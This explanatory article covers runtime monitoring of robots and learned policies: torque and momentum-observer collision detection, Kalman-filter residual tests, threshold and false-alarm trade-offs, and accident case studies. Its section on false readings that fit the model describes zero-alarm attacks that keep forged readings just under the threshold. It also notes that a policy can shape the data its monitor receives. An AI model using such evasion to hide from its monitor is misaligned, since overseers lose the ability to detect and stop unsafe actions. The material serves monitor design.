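# Monitoring AI Systems in the Physical World Through Their Own Sensors

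## What a runtime monitor does and which sensors it reads

A runtime monitor is software or hardware that checks a system while it operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. Robots, driverless cars, drones and spacecraft carry such monitors, and many of them read sensors the machine already has, such as those that measure the current in a motor, a gyroscope that measures roll rate, or a camera on the arm. *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey for NASA, defines a monitor as something that observes a system's behaviour and detects whether it is consistent with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system should do. An online monitor makes this check during operation, early enough to steer the system back into a good state, while an offline monitor checks the records later.

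In newer machines, the monitor often checks a policy, a program (usually a trained neural network) that turns observations into actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. These policies sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists object shape and position, lighting and the phrasing of the instruction among the things that can disrupt a VLA. In October 2026, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) still described generalist robot policies as brittle during execution.

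For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might carry parcels around an office building, sharing the corridors and lifts with people. A VLA controls the wheels and arm. The robot has wheel encoders, torque sensing in the arm joints, an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a camera and a lidar.

### From a reading to a response

A robot is lifting a parcel onto a shelf, and the sensor in its elbow joint reports a torque (a turning force) of 31% of the motor's rated maximum. That number means little by itself, since either a heavy parcel or a quick movement could explain it. The software therefore smooths out electrical noise, adds a timestamp, and uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque that the commanded movement should need. If the model predicts 18%, the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the predicted value, is 13 percentage points.

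A monitor needs a single number to act on, an anomaly score that rises as the data look less like normal operation. The absolute size of the residual will do:

score = |measured torque − calculated torque| = |31 − 18| = 13

If the threshold is 10, the monitor raises an alarm when the reading exceeds it. The arm manufacturer Mecademic offers a setting on its robots that works almost exactly this way. For each joint, the controller compares the difference between actual and calculated motor torque with a threshold. The manual suggests a threshold of about 10%, and a reading above that triggers an event whose effect the user chooses. Mecademic claims only that the function improves the chances of protecting the robot and its surroundings in a collision.

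When a monitor detects a problem, the robot can log the event, alert a person, slow down, stop, or hand over from the policy to a fallback controller, which is a simpler and better-checked program. Stopping when nothing is wrong interrupts the robot's work. In Hello Robot's support thread *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, a user asked why the arm kept halting in mid-movement. The company explained that the arm stops when motor torque passes a fixed threshold and doesn't move again until it receives a new position command, and that fast motion or a heavy payload can trigger this with nothing in the way. Because the monitor compared torque with a fixed limit rather than a calculated value, the torque needed to move quickly counted towards the alarm.

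The remedy was a less sensitive setting, which also lets harder knocks go undetected. Manufacturers leave much of this tuning to the customer. Franka, another robot-arm maker, provides a command for setting the contact and collision thresholds, and SEW-EURODRIVE's *Determining the collision threshold values* tells the installer to raise the values until false detections stop, then provoke a collision as a test. *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, which documents tests of an arm striking a device that imitates a belly muscle, a calf and a forehead, gives a contact threshold of 10 newtons, about the weight of a kilogram of flour.

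A bad sensor reading can cause a system to take the wrong physical action. On 7 October 2008, one of the three units that supply an Airbus A330 with air and motion data began to output false spikes. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down in response to spikes in angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to Goodloe and Pike, those computers in their normal mode keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever the crew does, and many of their decisions depend on data from these same units.

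### What the sensors can show

The office robot's encoders, joint torque sensors, accelerometer and gyroscope are internal sensors because they measure the robot's own state. Its camera and lidar are external sensors because they measure its surroundings, even though they are mounted on the robot.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel encoder | How far a wheel has turned | Speed and distance on a firm floor; a blocked wheel | Whether the wheel slipped, or whether someone picked the robot up |
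| Joint torque sensor | Turning force at a joint, sometimes inferred from motor current | An unexpected load; contact somewhere along the arm | Whether a person, a shelf or a heavy parcel caused the load |
| Accelerometer and gyroscope | Acceleration (including the effect of gravity) and rate of rotation | Bumps, tipping, falls | Position over more than a short time, because small errors add up |
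| Camera | Light from the scene | Which objects are present; whether the parcel is in the gripper | Anything in the dark or behind an obstacle; how hard the arm is pressing |
| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from reflected laser light | How close a wall or a person is | Many panes of glass; for a flat scanner, anything above or below its plane |

A monitor can close several of these gaps by comparing two sensors. If the wheels spin on a wet floor, for example, the encoders register two metres of travel while the distance the lidar measures to the wall ahead stays the same. Each reading looks normal on its own, but the monitor can detect the slip because the two disagree.

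The choice of sensor also determines which problems a monitor can detect. A torque monitor can react to contact during a movement but cannot detect whether a parcel ended up on the right shelf. *RoboMonitor* (2026) instead describes a separate model that uses recent images from several cameras to estimate which phase of the task the robot is in, whether it has failed and whether it has finished. The model's first training stage also uses recorded robot state and commands, but in operation it relies on images, so it would miss the robot's elbow pressing into someone outside the cameras' view.

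### Faults, anomalies, failures and unsafe actions

People use these words loosely, and a monitor built to detect one of the four may miss the other three entirely.

A component fault is a defect in a part. For example, the relay that should cut motor power when somebody presses the emergency stop may have welded shut. Nobody has pressed the button this month, the sensor readings look normal, the parcels arrive, and the robot has done nothing dangerous. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for this field. It defines a fault as the presumed cause of an error, and an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant.

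A fault can stay hidden for years. On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth pitched up by itself, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) traces the event to a unit in which one accelerometer had just failed and another had failed in June 2001. Goodloe and Pike explain that the accelerometer that failed first kept producing high values, which the software ignored. The maintenance computer had logged the fault, but the unit did not check that log at start-up, and when the second accelerometer failed, a software bug let the unit use the first one's false values again. The fault was not strictly dormant, since anyone who looked at that sensor's raw output would have noticed something wrong, but the unit's own error handling kept it hidden.

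An anomaly is data unlike those of normal operation. Some monitors measure how far an observation lies from the training data, but Agia points out that such a difference need not lead to a failure. For example, if someone hangs paper lanterns along the corridor overnight, the camera images will differ from everything in the policy's training data and the anomaly score will jump, but the robot can still deliver its parcel safely, with all its parts working.

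In a task failure, the robot does not do its job. For example, it may deliver a parcel to the wrong person because two people named Chen work in the building. No part is defective, the sensor readings match those of a hundred earlier deliveries, and nobody is at risk. Agia describes a related case, in which a policy issues consistent commands while the robot stalls or drifts away from its task. A check for erratic commands would miss this, so his monitor adds a separate check on progress.

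An unsafe action exposes someone or something to harm, whether or not harm follows. Every morning the office robot takes a blind corner at full speed, and so far nobody has come the other way. The hardware works and the parcels arrive on time. Because the robot does this daily, the readings are also perfectly normal for it, and a monitor that learned "normal" from the robot's own past records would give the corner a low score. (Avizienis and colleagues count design mistakes as faults too, and by their definition there is surely one behind this habit. That is why the narrower term "component fault" is useful.)

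### Why check during operation

Goodloe and Pike explain why engineers already could not rely on checks before deployment, the obvious alternative to runtime monitoring, to establish that an aircraft would behave correctly. The accepted target for flight-critical computers is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. No test programme can demonstrate that rate, because one machine would need more than 110,000 years to run for a billion hours. Proving the code correct mathematically was also impractical for industrial designs.

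Learned policies make proof harder still. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that try to prove that a neural network controller will satisfy a specification from every starting state in some set. One large family of these methods computes all the states the robot could reach. This requires an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, which nobody has for a place like a busy office corridor, and researchers have mostly demonstrated it on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many of the tools also handle only fairly small networks of a simple type, while the best current policies use transformers and diffusion models. Work on verifying those is at an early stage.

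A monitor avoids the problem by checking only the current run. Manganaris and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which monitoring scales to complex systems but gives weaker guarantees. Unlike a proof, which covers every run its assumptions allow, a monitor can report only that the current run is going wrong, and it may do so late.

A monitor may use an explicit rule to define what counts as wrong. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measured quantities over time, can express "always stay at least half a metre from people" and also gives a score for how well a run satisfies the rule. Here the score is the smallest value of (distance − 0.5) over the run. A robot that passes people at 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 metres scores 0.1. The monitor again compares a score with a threshold, since a score below zero means the robot has broken the rule. No one has such a formula for "pack the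 shelf sensibly", so designers use implicit standards instead: examples of known failures, how much the current data differ from familiar data, or an assessment by a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images.

Some rules are written so that no monitor could ever detect a violation. For example, a monitor can never declare "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" broken, because the delivery might still come. Goodloe and Pike note that the usual fix is to add a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", which a monitor can check against a clock.

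### Where the monitor can sit

A monitor for the office robot could have any of three positions:

```
INSIDE THE POLICY
  robot's sensors -> policy with built-in monitor -> motors

BESIDE THE POLICY, ON THE SAME COMPUTER
  robot's sensors -> policy  -> motors
  robot's sensors -> monitor -> alarm or stop

ON SEPARATE HARDWARE
  robot's sensors -> policy  -> motors
  monitor's own sensors -> monitor -> alarm or stop
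```

A monitor inside the policy uses signals that the network already produces, such as how much its planned movements change from one moment to the next. This takes little extra computation and gives the monitor information that no outside observer has. However, a network that misreads the scene may still produce steady, confident signals.

A monitor can be a separate program that runs beside the policy and applies its own model to the same camera images and torques. It still shares a processor, a power supply and a sensor feed with the policy. Goodloe and Pike note that, for aircraft computers, running the monitor on the same hardware costs less, but separate hardware lowers the chance that one fault disables both the monitor and the system it checks. Separate hardware also adds weight, uses power and introduces new parts that can break, so Goodloe and Pike require that the system with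 its monitor be at least as reliable as the system alone.

A second computer does not help much, though, if its data come from the first. Goodloe and Pike point out that a monitor listening on the machine's shared data line can infer the health of a process only from the messages that the process sends. Giving the monitor a private line does not remove that dependence, because each process must still send its own state. They also recount a Space Shuttle countdown in which several computers checked one another by voting. A diode failed in a unit that relayed sensor data to all of them, so different computers received different values. The computers voted out one healthy computer and, three seconds later, another. The faulty relay unit stayed in service until engineers called off the launch and found it.

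This is why the third position in the diagram includes sensors, such as a lidar wired only to the monitor, as well as a processor. The Shuttle's diode corrupted data by accident, but the office robot's policy influences the data during normal operation, since it points the camera wherever it drives and can block the view with its own arm. Software on a shared computer may also be able to change a reading before the monitor receives it. For any monitor, one has to ask who or what controls the data it receives.

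## Comparing sensor readings with a physical model

The torque check on the office robot's arm used a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points. That can work for one joint whose readings scatter by a known amount, but a robot makes many comparisons, and some of its sensors are much noisier than others. A half-metre difference between reading and prediction would be normal for a phone's satellite positioning but alarming for a lidar. A monitor therefore needs a prediction for every reading and a measure of how much the reading normally differs from it.

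### Predicting the next reading

A Kalman filter supplies both. It is an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a machine's state, such as its position and speed, by combining a model's predictions with new sensor readings. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out the standard form. The filter holds an estimate of the state, x̂, and a matrix C converts that estimate into the reading the sensor should give. When the actual reading y arrives, the residual is

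r = y − C·x̂

The filter then predicts the next state from its current estimate, the command u and the residual:

next x̂ = F·x̂ + G·u + L·r

F describes how the state changes by itself, and G describes the effect of the command. The gain L sets how much of the residual the filter treats as a real change in the state. The Kalman filter uses the gain that minimizes the average squared error of the estimate, so a noisy sensor gets a small gain.

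Suppose the office robot drives east across a lobby at 1 metre per second, and its lidar gives a position ten times a second. The filter predicts 10.1 m and the lidar reading is 10.4 m, so the residual is 0.3 m. With a gain of 0.2, the next prediction is 10.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 10.26 m. Without the correction it would have been 10.2 m.

To decide whether a residual is too large, the monitor calculates a test value:

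z = rᵀ·Σ⁻¹·r

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals, which records how widely each one scatters in normal operation and how they vary together. If the residuals are independent, the formula divides each by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. For example, if the robot's position differs from the prediction by 0.3 m to the east and 0.4 m to the north, and each residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, then

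z = (0.3 / 0.1)² + (0.4 / 0.1)² = 9 + 16 = 25

If the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, z follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. Its average equals the number of readings, in this case two. With two readings, z exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time, so a designer who accepts false alarms on 1% of tests sets the threshold there. A value of 25 would occur by chance less than once in 250,000 tests. (At ten tests a second, 1% still means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, which is why the choice of false-alarm rate needs a section of its own.)

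The matrix Σ also lets the test detect unusual combinations of residuals. Suppose the lidar's two position errors usually have the same sign, with a correlation of 0.8. Residuals of +0.3 and +0.4 m then give a z of about 16, while +0.3 and −0.4 m give about 123.

These percentages depend on Murguia and Ruths's assumptions of a linear system and bell-curve noise, neither of which holds in traffic. In *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020) used an extended Kalman filter to predict a car's motion from the movements of the car ahead. The filter replaces a nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the current estimate. The delay in the car's response to the one ahead biased the residuals and distorted their distribution, so the chi-squared test was no longer suitable. A model trained on normal data detected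 anomalies better, although longer delays still hurt its performance.

### Detecting contact from an arm's momentum

The same comparison can reveal a collision even when every sensor works, because the model leaves out the contact force. The office robot's torque check is the oldest version of this idea, dating from 1989. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (Johnston, Shihora and Simaan, 2025) describes its weaknesses. The calculation needs each joint's acceleration, but the encoders measure only position, so the software must differentiate twice, which greatly amplifies noise. Friction that the model leaves out also looks like contact.

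The momentum observer, which Johnston and colleagues trace to work by De Luca and Mattone in 2003, removes the need for acceleration. Galbally and Jorda (2018), in *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators*, derive it from the arm's equation of motion:

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) = τm + τc

In this equation, q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations. The mass matrix M(q) gives the arm's resistance to acceleration in its current pose. C (a different matrix from the one in the Kalman filter) accounts for the forces that arise from rotation, and g(q) accounts for gravity. The motors supply the torque τm, and τc is the unknown torque from contact.

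The arm's momentum is

p = M(q)·q̇

Its rate of change is Ṁ·q̇ + M·q̈. The equation of motion provides a substitute for M·q̈, and a standard property of robot arms, Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, simplifies the rest:

ṗ = τm + τc − g + Cᵀ·q̇

The acceleration has gone. The monitor can measure or calculate everything in this equation except τc, so it can work out what momentum the arm would have without any contact and compare that with the actual momentum. For an arm that starts at rest, the observer's output is

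γ = K·[p − ∫(τm − g + Cᵀ·q̇ + γ) dt]

The γ inside the integral makes the effect of old pushes fade. Without it, the output would keep accumulating every past contact and every small model error. Differentiating the expression gives

γ̇ = K·(τc − γ)

The output therefore moves towards the contact torque at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, which is how a first-order filter behaves. *SafePR* (2025), which applies the observer to robots with several linked chains, gives the gain K in units of one per second. After a sudden, steady contact, the output is

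γ(t) = τc·(1 − e^(−K·t))

If a contact suddenly adds 10 newton-metres (Nm) to a joint with a gain of 50 per second, an alarm with a threshold of 4 Nm triggers when 1 − e^(−50t) reaches 0.4, which takes about 10 milliseconds. A threshold of 2 Nm cuts this to about 4.5 milliseconds.

The lower threshold makes false alarms more likely. If the model misjudges friction by 1.5 Nm, the output settles at 1.5 Nm with nothing touching the arm, and a threshold of 2 Nm leaves only 0.5 Nm for noise and other errors. With the 4 Nm threshold, the same friction error makes the alarm time depend on the direction of the contact. The alarm takes about 6 milliseconds if the contact torque has the same sign as the error and about 16 milliseconds if it has the opposite sign. If the model is exact, a steady 3 Nm contact never triggers the 4 Nm alarm.

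Raising the gain also speeds up detection, and a gain of 100 per second halves all these times. However, *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) notes that a high gain amplifies noise and can cause false alarms, while a low gain delays the output and can make the monitor miss contacts. Its method eases this trade-off by adding data from inertial sensors.

The observer also gives some information about where the contact happened. A push on the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base, but not the wrist, so the last joint with a clear output indicates which link was touched. Calculating the exact position and force requires more joint readings. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (Galbally and Jorda, 2025) considers a contact in a flat plane, which has three unknowns (two force components and a position), while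 a leg with two joints supplies only two torques. Their analytical method therefore needs at least three joint readings between the contact and the base. In their simulation of a four-joint arm, the estimates came within 0.5 N of the true force and 1 cm of the true position, apart from a peak at the moment of impact.

Some robots use the observer for ordinary work as well as for safety. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), a robot hand uses it to detect when each finger has touched an object. The software registers a touch only when the outside torque is high and the finger is nearly stationary, which reduces the chance that friction during movement counts as a touch.

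### Results on real robots

Detection on hardware can take far longer than ten milliseconds. Van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues (2022), in *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator*, mounted a six-joint arm on the four-legged robot ANYmal. They produced 416 collisions by pushing a hand-held force sensor against the robot or letting the arm run into it, and used 40 of them to compare six ways of estimating the outside force. The basic momentum observer had the shortest delay, at 159 milliseconds, and the slowest method took 185. The observer's noise was also less than half that of the direct torque calculation (0.30 N against 0.72 N), which supports avoiding the use of acceleration in the estimate. However, the observer's estimates of peak force were off by 34%.

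Part of the delay came from another filter. Errors in the robot model had shifted the force estimates by a constant of about 7 N, and van Dam and colleagues removed such offsets by filtering out slow changes. This also stops an unexpected load on the arm from causing a permanent alarm. However, the filter also removes a push that builds up gradually, and they claim only that their method detects forces that rise fast.

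Van Dam and colleagues then compared two kinds of threshold. A constant threshold has to stay above the largest errors that ordinary motion produces, even when the arm is still. A dynamic threshold rises when the joints move quickly or the force estimates scatter widely, and falls when they settle. Dynamic thresholds detected collisions 14 milliseconds sooner on average, a modest gain given a total delay of around 160 milliseconds. They nevertheless chose constant thresholds, with separate values for standing, moving the arm and trotting, because these performed no worse overall and the dynamic ones depended on delicate tuning. Johnston and colleagues instead calculate how uncertainty in the robot's motion would affect the observer's output and base their recommended thresholds on that.

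With constant thresholds, the ANYmal monitor detected 99% of the collisions with a precision of 98%, so about 2% of its alarms were counted as false. These figures describe a mostly stationary robot, since only 12 of the 416 collisions happened while it trotted. Every miss was among those 12. A 99% detection rate implies three to six misses, so the monitor missed between a quarter and half of the collisions during trotting. Foot impacts added up to 35 N of noise to the force estimate, and some of the missed collisions were weaker than 10 N. The precision also reflects false alarms per collision rather than per hour of operation, so an operator can't use it to work out how often the robot would stop unnecessarily.

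One way to deal with friction is to learn the arm's normal behaviour from data. Dalla Libera, Tosello and colleagues (2019), in *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression*, recorded a UR10 industrial arm moving without contact. They then predicted the current in each motor with a statistical method that bases its predictions on similar past cases. Standard versions of the method worked while the arm moved but failed when it was nearly still. In one test the arm returned to the same pose several times, and its first motor drew three different currents there because static friction does not depend on the pose alone. A model given only position, velocity and acceleration could not have predicted all three.

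Dalla Libera and colleagues therefore added the joint's distance from its commanded position and the current the controller had requested. A person then pushed the arm four times, twice while it was moving and twice while it was nearly still, and the residual rose clearly only during the pushes. This shows that the signal is usable, but the researchers did not set a threshold, so the test did not measure detection delay or error rate.

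Extra inputs like these can also hide a contact. When a push moves a joint away from its commanded position, the controller increases the current to compensate. A model that receives both the actual and commanded positions may predict this increase, leaving only a small residual. *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for learned predictors and reduces it by withholding the joint states from the last three time steps, so the model predicts the present torque from older states and the commands. The model also gives less weight to joints whose residuals vary widely in normal motion.

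Tests of the method used two robot arms without torque sensors, the low-cost ARX L5 and the right arm of the Unitree G1 humanoid. On both, software estimates torque from motor signals. Each arm completed 45 trials, pushing stacks of books that took 1.5 to 5.5 N to move.

| Method | Contacts detected, ARX | Contacts detected, G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model of the arm | 0% | 42.2% |
| Earlier learned predictor | 0% | 16.3% |
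| CoPRE | 74.1% | 82.2% |

The physical model scored zero on the ARX because its threshold was higher than any error the books produced. Every method tested on that arm had to use the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms in the calibration data, which included stops, reversals and changes of speed. The physical model left out joint friction, so its errors in free motion pushed its threshold up. A carefully measured model would probably have done better. On the G1, CoPRE gave false alarms during 1.37% of the contact-free pushing motion, against 0.80% for the physical model, so some of its extra sensitivity may come from a looser threshold.

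Other recent work reports similar problems with purely physical models. *FACTR 2* (2026) describes them as laborious to build and poor at handling dead zones, where a small motor command produces no movement, and torque ripple, a repeating variation in torque as a motor turns. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) reports that a conventional momentum observer cannot reliably replace a force sensor because of joint friction and missing parts of the model. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) keeps the observer but adds a neural network to correct its errors. One test changes the simulated robot's mass properties to 0.8 or 1.2 times the values in the observer's model. An office robot creates the same kind of mismatch when it picks up a parcel of unknown weight.

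Contacts are harder to detect on humanoids because the robots aren't bolted to the floor. An observer has to separate a push on the shoulder from the forces of the ground on the feet, which requires accurate force measurements at the ankles. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SixthSense*, point out that real humanoids rarely have these measurements, and that different contacts can produce almost identical readings. They trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated episodes to generate contacts that could explain one second of joint and motion data. On recordings from a real G1 humanoid, it performed best overall among the learned methods they compared. The network starts a calculation ten times a second, so a new contact can wait up to 100 milliseconds before processing begins, and each calculation then takes about 50 milliseconds.

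### False readings that fit the model

A residual test detects a fault only while the readings and predictions disagree, and the filter keeps adjusting its predictions towards the readings. If the lidar in the lobby suddenly starts to place the robot 0.5 m too far east, the first residual, ignoring noise, is 0.5 m and z is 25, above the threshold of 9.21. With a gain of 0.2, each reading moves the position estimate a fifth of the way towards the lidar's position. The next residuals are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26 m, and z falls to 16, 10.2 and 6.6. The alarm stops after three readings, although the lidar error has not changed. One second after the fault began, the position estimate is about 45 cm out.

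A slow drift may cause no alarm at all. Wang and colleagues define gradual drift as a small change in the data that can grow into a large error over time. If the lidar's eastward reading drifts by 1 mm each time, the residual settles where the correction matches the drift:

residual = drift per reading / gain = 1 mm / 0.2 = 5 mm

A 5 mm discrepancy is tiny beside normal scatter of 10 cm, yet after a minute the estimate is about 60 cm wrong. Cumulative tests such as CUSUM can detect some persistent errors by adding up small excesses over many readings, but 5 mm adds very little to the total. Comparing the lidar with the wheels over the whole minute would not be conclusive either. If each tenth of a second adds about 2 cm of random wheel error, the wheel-based position is uncertain by about 50 cm after a minute.

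An attacker can do more damage than drift. Murguia and Ruths study an attacker who replaces readings on their way to the controller or installs malware on the controller. In what they call a zero-alarm attack, the false readings never push the test value past the threshold. In the lobby, an attacker who knew the filter could choose every reading to give a residual of 0.30 m to the east and none to the north. Each z would be 9, just below the threshold, and each reading would move the estimate another 6 cm away from the truth, or 60 cm every second, which is sixty times as fast as the drift.

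A complete absence of alarms could reveal such an attacker, since a healthy detector with a 1% threshold should occasionally raise a false one. Murguia and Ruths cite other work on attacks that avoid this by keeping the alarm rate close to normal. They calculate how far an undetected attacker could push the system, so the designer at least knows how much damage to expect. An accidental fault can also stay hidden if the controller compensates for it, which is one of the ways a system's own actions affect its sensors.

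### True readings that fail the test

Discarding every reading that fails the test can keep bad data out of the estimate, but Wang and colleagues warn that this can be just as dangerous as accepting false data. If a car ahead brakes hard, the data change abruptly, and a following car that discards them as a sensor fault may not brake in time.

Discarding readings can also make an error persist. Suppose someone picks up the office robot and puts it down two metres away. The next lidar reading is correct but fails the test, so the filter discards it and continues from its old position, and the reading after that fails for the same reason. A filter that recalculates its uncertainty will accept larger residuals the longer it goes without a correction, but with 2 cm of wheel error per step it would take nearly two minutes to accept a two-metre gap.

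A lunar lander crashed after its software made this kind of error. On 26 April 2023 Japan time, the Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander of the Japanese company ispace began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km. According to ispace (2023), the lander flew over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater on its way to the landing site. Its sensor, which SpaceNews identified as a laser rangefinder, correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude as the ground dropped away. The gap between this reading and the software's altitude estimate was larger than the designers had expected, so the software treated the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on.

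The lander then carried out the rest of its landing sequence correctly, but using the wrong altitude. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

ispace had added the rejection rule to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. In the Airbus upset of 2008, the flight computers acted on false spikes, and a rule of this kind exists to prevent exactly that. But a large residual shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree, and on Hakuto-R the prediction was wrong. ispace named a change of landing site as a major contributing factor. It had made the change after the critical design review of February 2021, and although it ran many landing simulations, they did not adequately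 represent the terrain along the new route.

The company's next lander failed because of a real sensor problem. On 6 June 2025 its laser rangefinder delivered valid measurements too late for the craft to slow down, and it hit the surface hard. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software as the cause and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

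## Setting the alarm threshold

All the monitors described so far compare a score with a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. Waiting for more evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but it increases the detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to the alarm. This trade-off is the same whether the score comes from a torque sensor, a chi-squared test or a neural network.

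### False alarms per hour

Even a low false-alarm rate per reading can stop a robot frequently. At 10 readings a second, a monitor makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

Suppose the office robot's operator will accept one false alarm per eight-hour shift. That is one in 288,000 readings, which would require raising the threshold for the lidar test from the lobby from 9.21 to about 25.1. If we ignore noise, the monitor would then miss the sudden half-metre lidar error, whose test value peaked at 25.

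The operator could instead keep the threshold of 9.21 and require three high values in a row. A healthy sensor exceeds 9.21 on 1% of readings, so if the readings are independent, three in a row exceed it about once per million readings, or once every 28 hours. The lidar error gave 25, 16 and 10.2, so the alarm would come on the third reading, 0.2 seconds later than with the original rule. Requiring four high values would miss the error, because the fourth value was 6.6. Real disturbances, such as a reflection from a polished floor, often last for several readings, so false alarms would be more frequent than once every 28 hours.

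### How many alarms are right

Operators also need to know how often an alarm means that something is wrong. This depends on how often the robot fails in the first place. Suppose the office robot makes 1,000 delivery attempts and 20 of them fail. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes gives

- 0.90 × 20 = 18 correct alarms
- 0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms

Of the 67 alarms, 18 (27%) are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the alarms to be correct.

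Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the share of attempts that fail, TPR is the share of failures the monitor catches, and FPR is the share of successes it wrongly flags.

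The formula also shows why a monitor can look better in tests than in everyday use. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main set of simulated tasks, 1,258 of 2,180 attempts (58%) failed. At one of their thresholds, the monitor flagged 19.2% of successes on familiar tasks, and 85.5% of its alarms were right. If the same monitor watched a robot that failed 2% of the time, only about 10% of its alarms would be right, even if it caught every failure.

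### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, lets a monitor respond to a problem that never produces one very high score. Murguia and Ruths apply it to the test value z from the Kalman filter:

S = max(0, previous S + z − b)

The monitor keeps a running sum S. For each new z, it adds z to S, subtracts a constant b, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Murguia and Ruths show that b must be larger than the normal average of z, because otherwise S can keep growing until it causes a false alarm, however high τ is. For the lidar's position, that average is two. If b is much larger than the average, though, the monitor can miss a real fault.

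For example, a dirty lens might make the lidar noisier and raise the average z from 2 to 5. A test on single readings with the threshold of 25.1 would raise an alarm after about 15 seconds on average. A CUSUM with b = 3 and τ = 35 gives roughly the same false-alarm rate, about one per shift, and detects the dirty lens in about 2 seconds. Both figures assume independent readings and bell-curve noise. No simple formula gives τ exactly, so Murguia and Ruths divide the possible values of S into small steps and calculate how long the sum takes on average to reach the threshold by chance.

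Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes a version that needs no model of the noise. It first converts each score into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of past normal scores that were at least as high as the new one. A low p-value therefore means an unusual score. The sum then counts low p-values:

S = max(0, previous S + 1[p < α] − α)

The term 1[p < α] equals 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05, a p-value below 0.05 adds 0.95 to the sum and any other p-value subtracts 0.05. If the alarm threshold h is 3, four low p-values in a row bring the sum to 0.95, 1.90, 2.85 and 3.80, and the fourth triggers the alarm.

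The weakness of this rule is that the sum has no downward drift in normal operation. With a large set of past scores, about 5% of normal p-values fall below 0.05. The average change per reading is then

0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0

The sum wanders up and down at random, and since it can't go below zero, it soon reaches 3 by chance. If the p-values are independent, this takes about 240 readings on average, or 24 seconds at 10 readings a second. Subtracting 0.10 instead of 0.05 gives the sum a downward drift, with a large effect on the average time between false alarms:

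| Amount subtracted | h = 3 (four low values in a row) | h = 6 (seven low values in a row) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 0.10 | 2.5 minutes | 2.7 hours |

Both versions need the same number of consecutive low values to raise an alarm, so the larger subtraction doesn't delay the alarm when a fault makes every value low. It does make the monitor less sensitive to a fault that makes only 8% of the values low, because the sum still drifts downwards.

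Gupta claims the method has "formal false-alarm bounds" but does not state a bound or give a value for h. Without downward drift, a useful bound would have to specify h and a number of readings, such as "at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 readings". It would also have to assume something about how successive p-values depend on one another, because a robot's scores a tenth of a second apart are usually similar.

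*CURA* (2026), which monitors AI agents that operate computers, limits the chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs. It treats the p-values as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets at each step that the next p-value will be low. In normal operation the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches that level, which is 20 for α = 0.05. In a test with α = 0.1, the method flagged 9.7% of successful runs, just under the 10% limit, but it caught fewer failures than the CUSUM it replaced.

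### Setting a threshold from past runs

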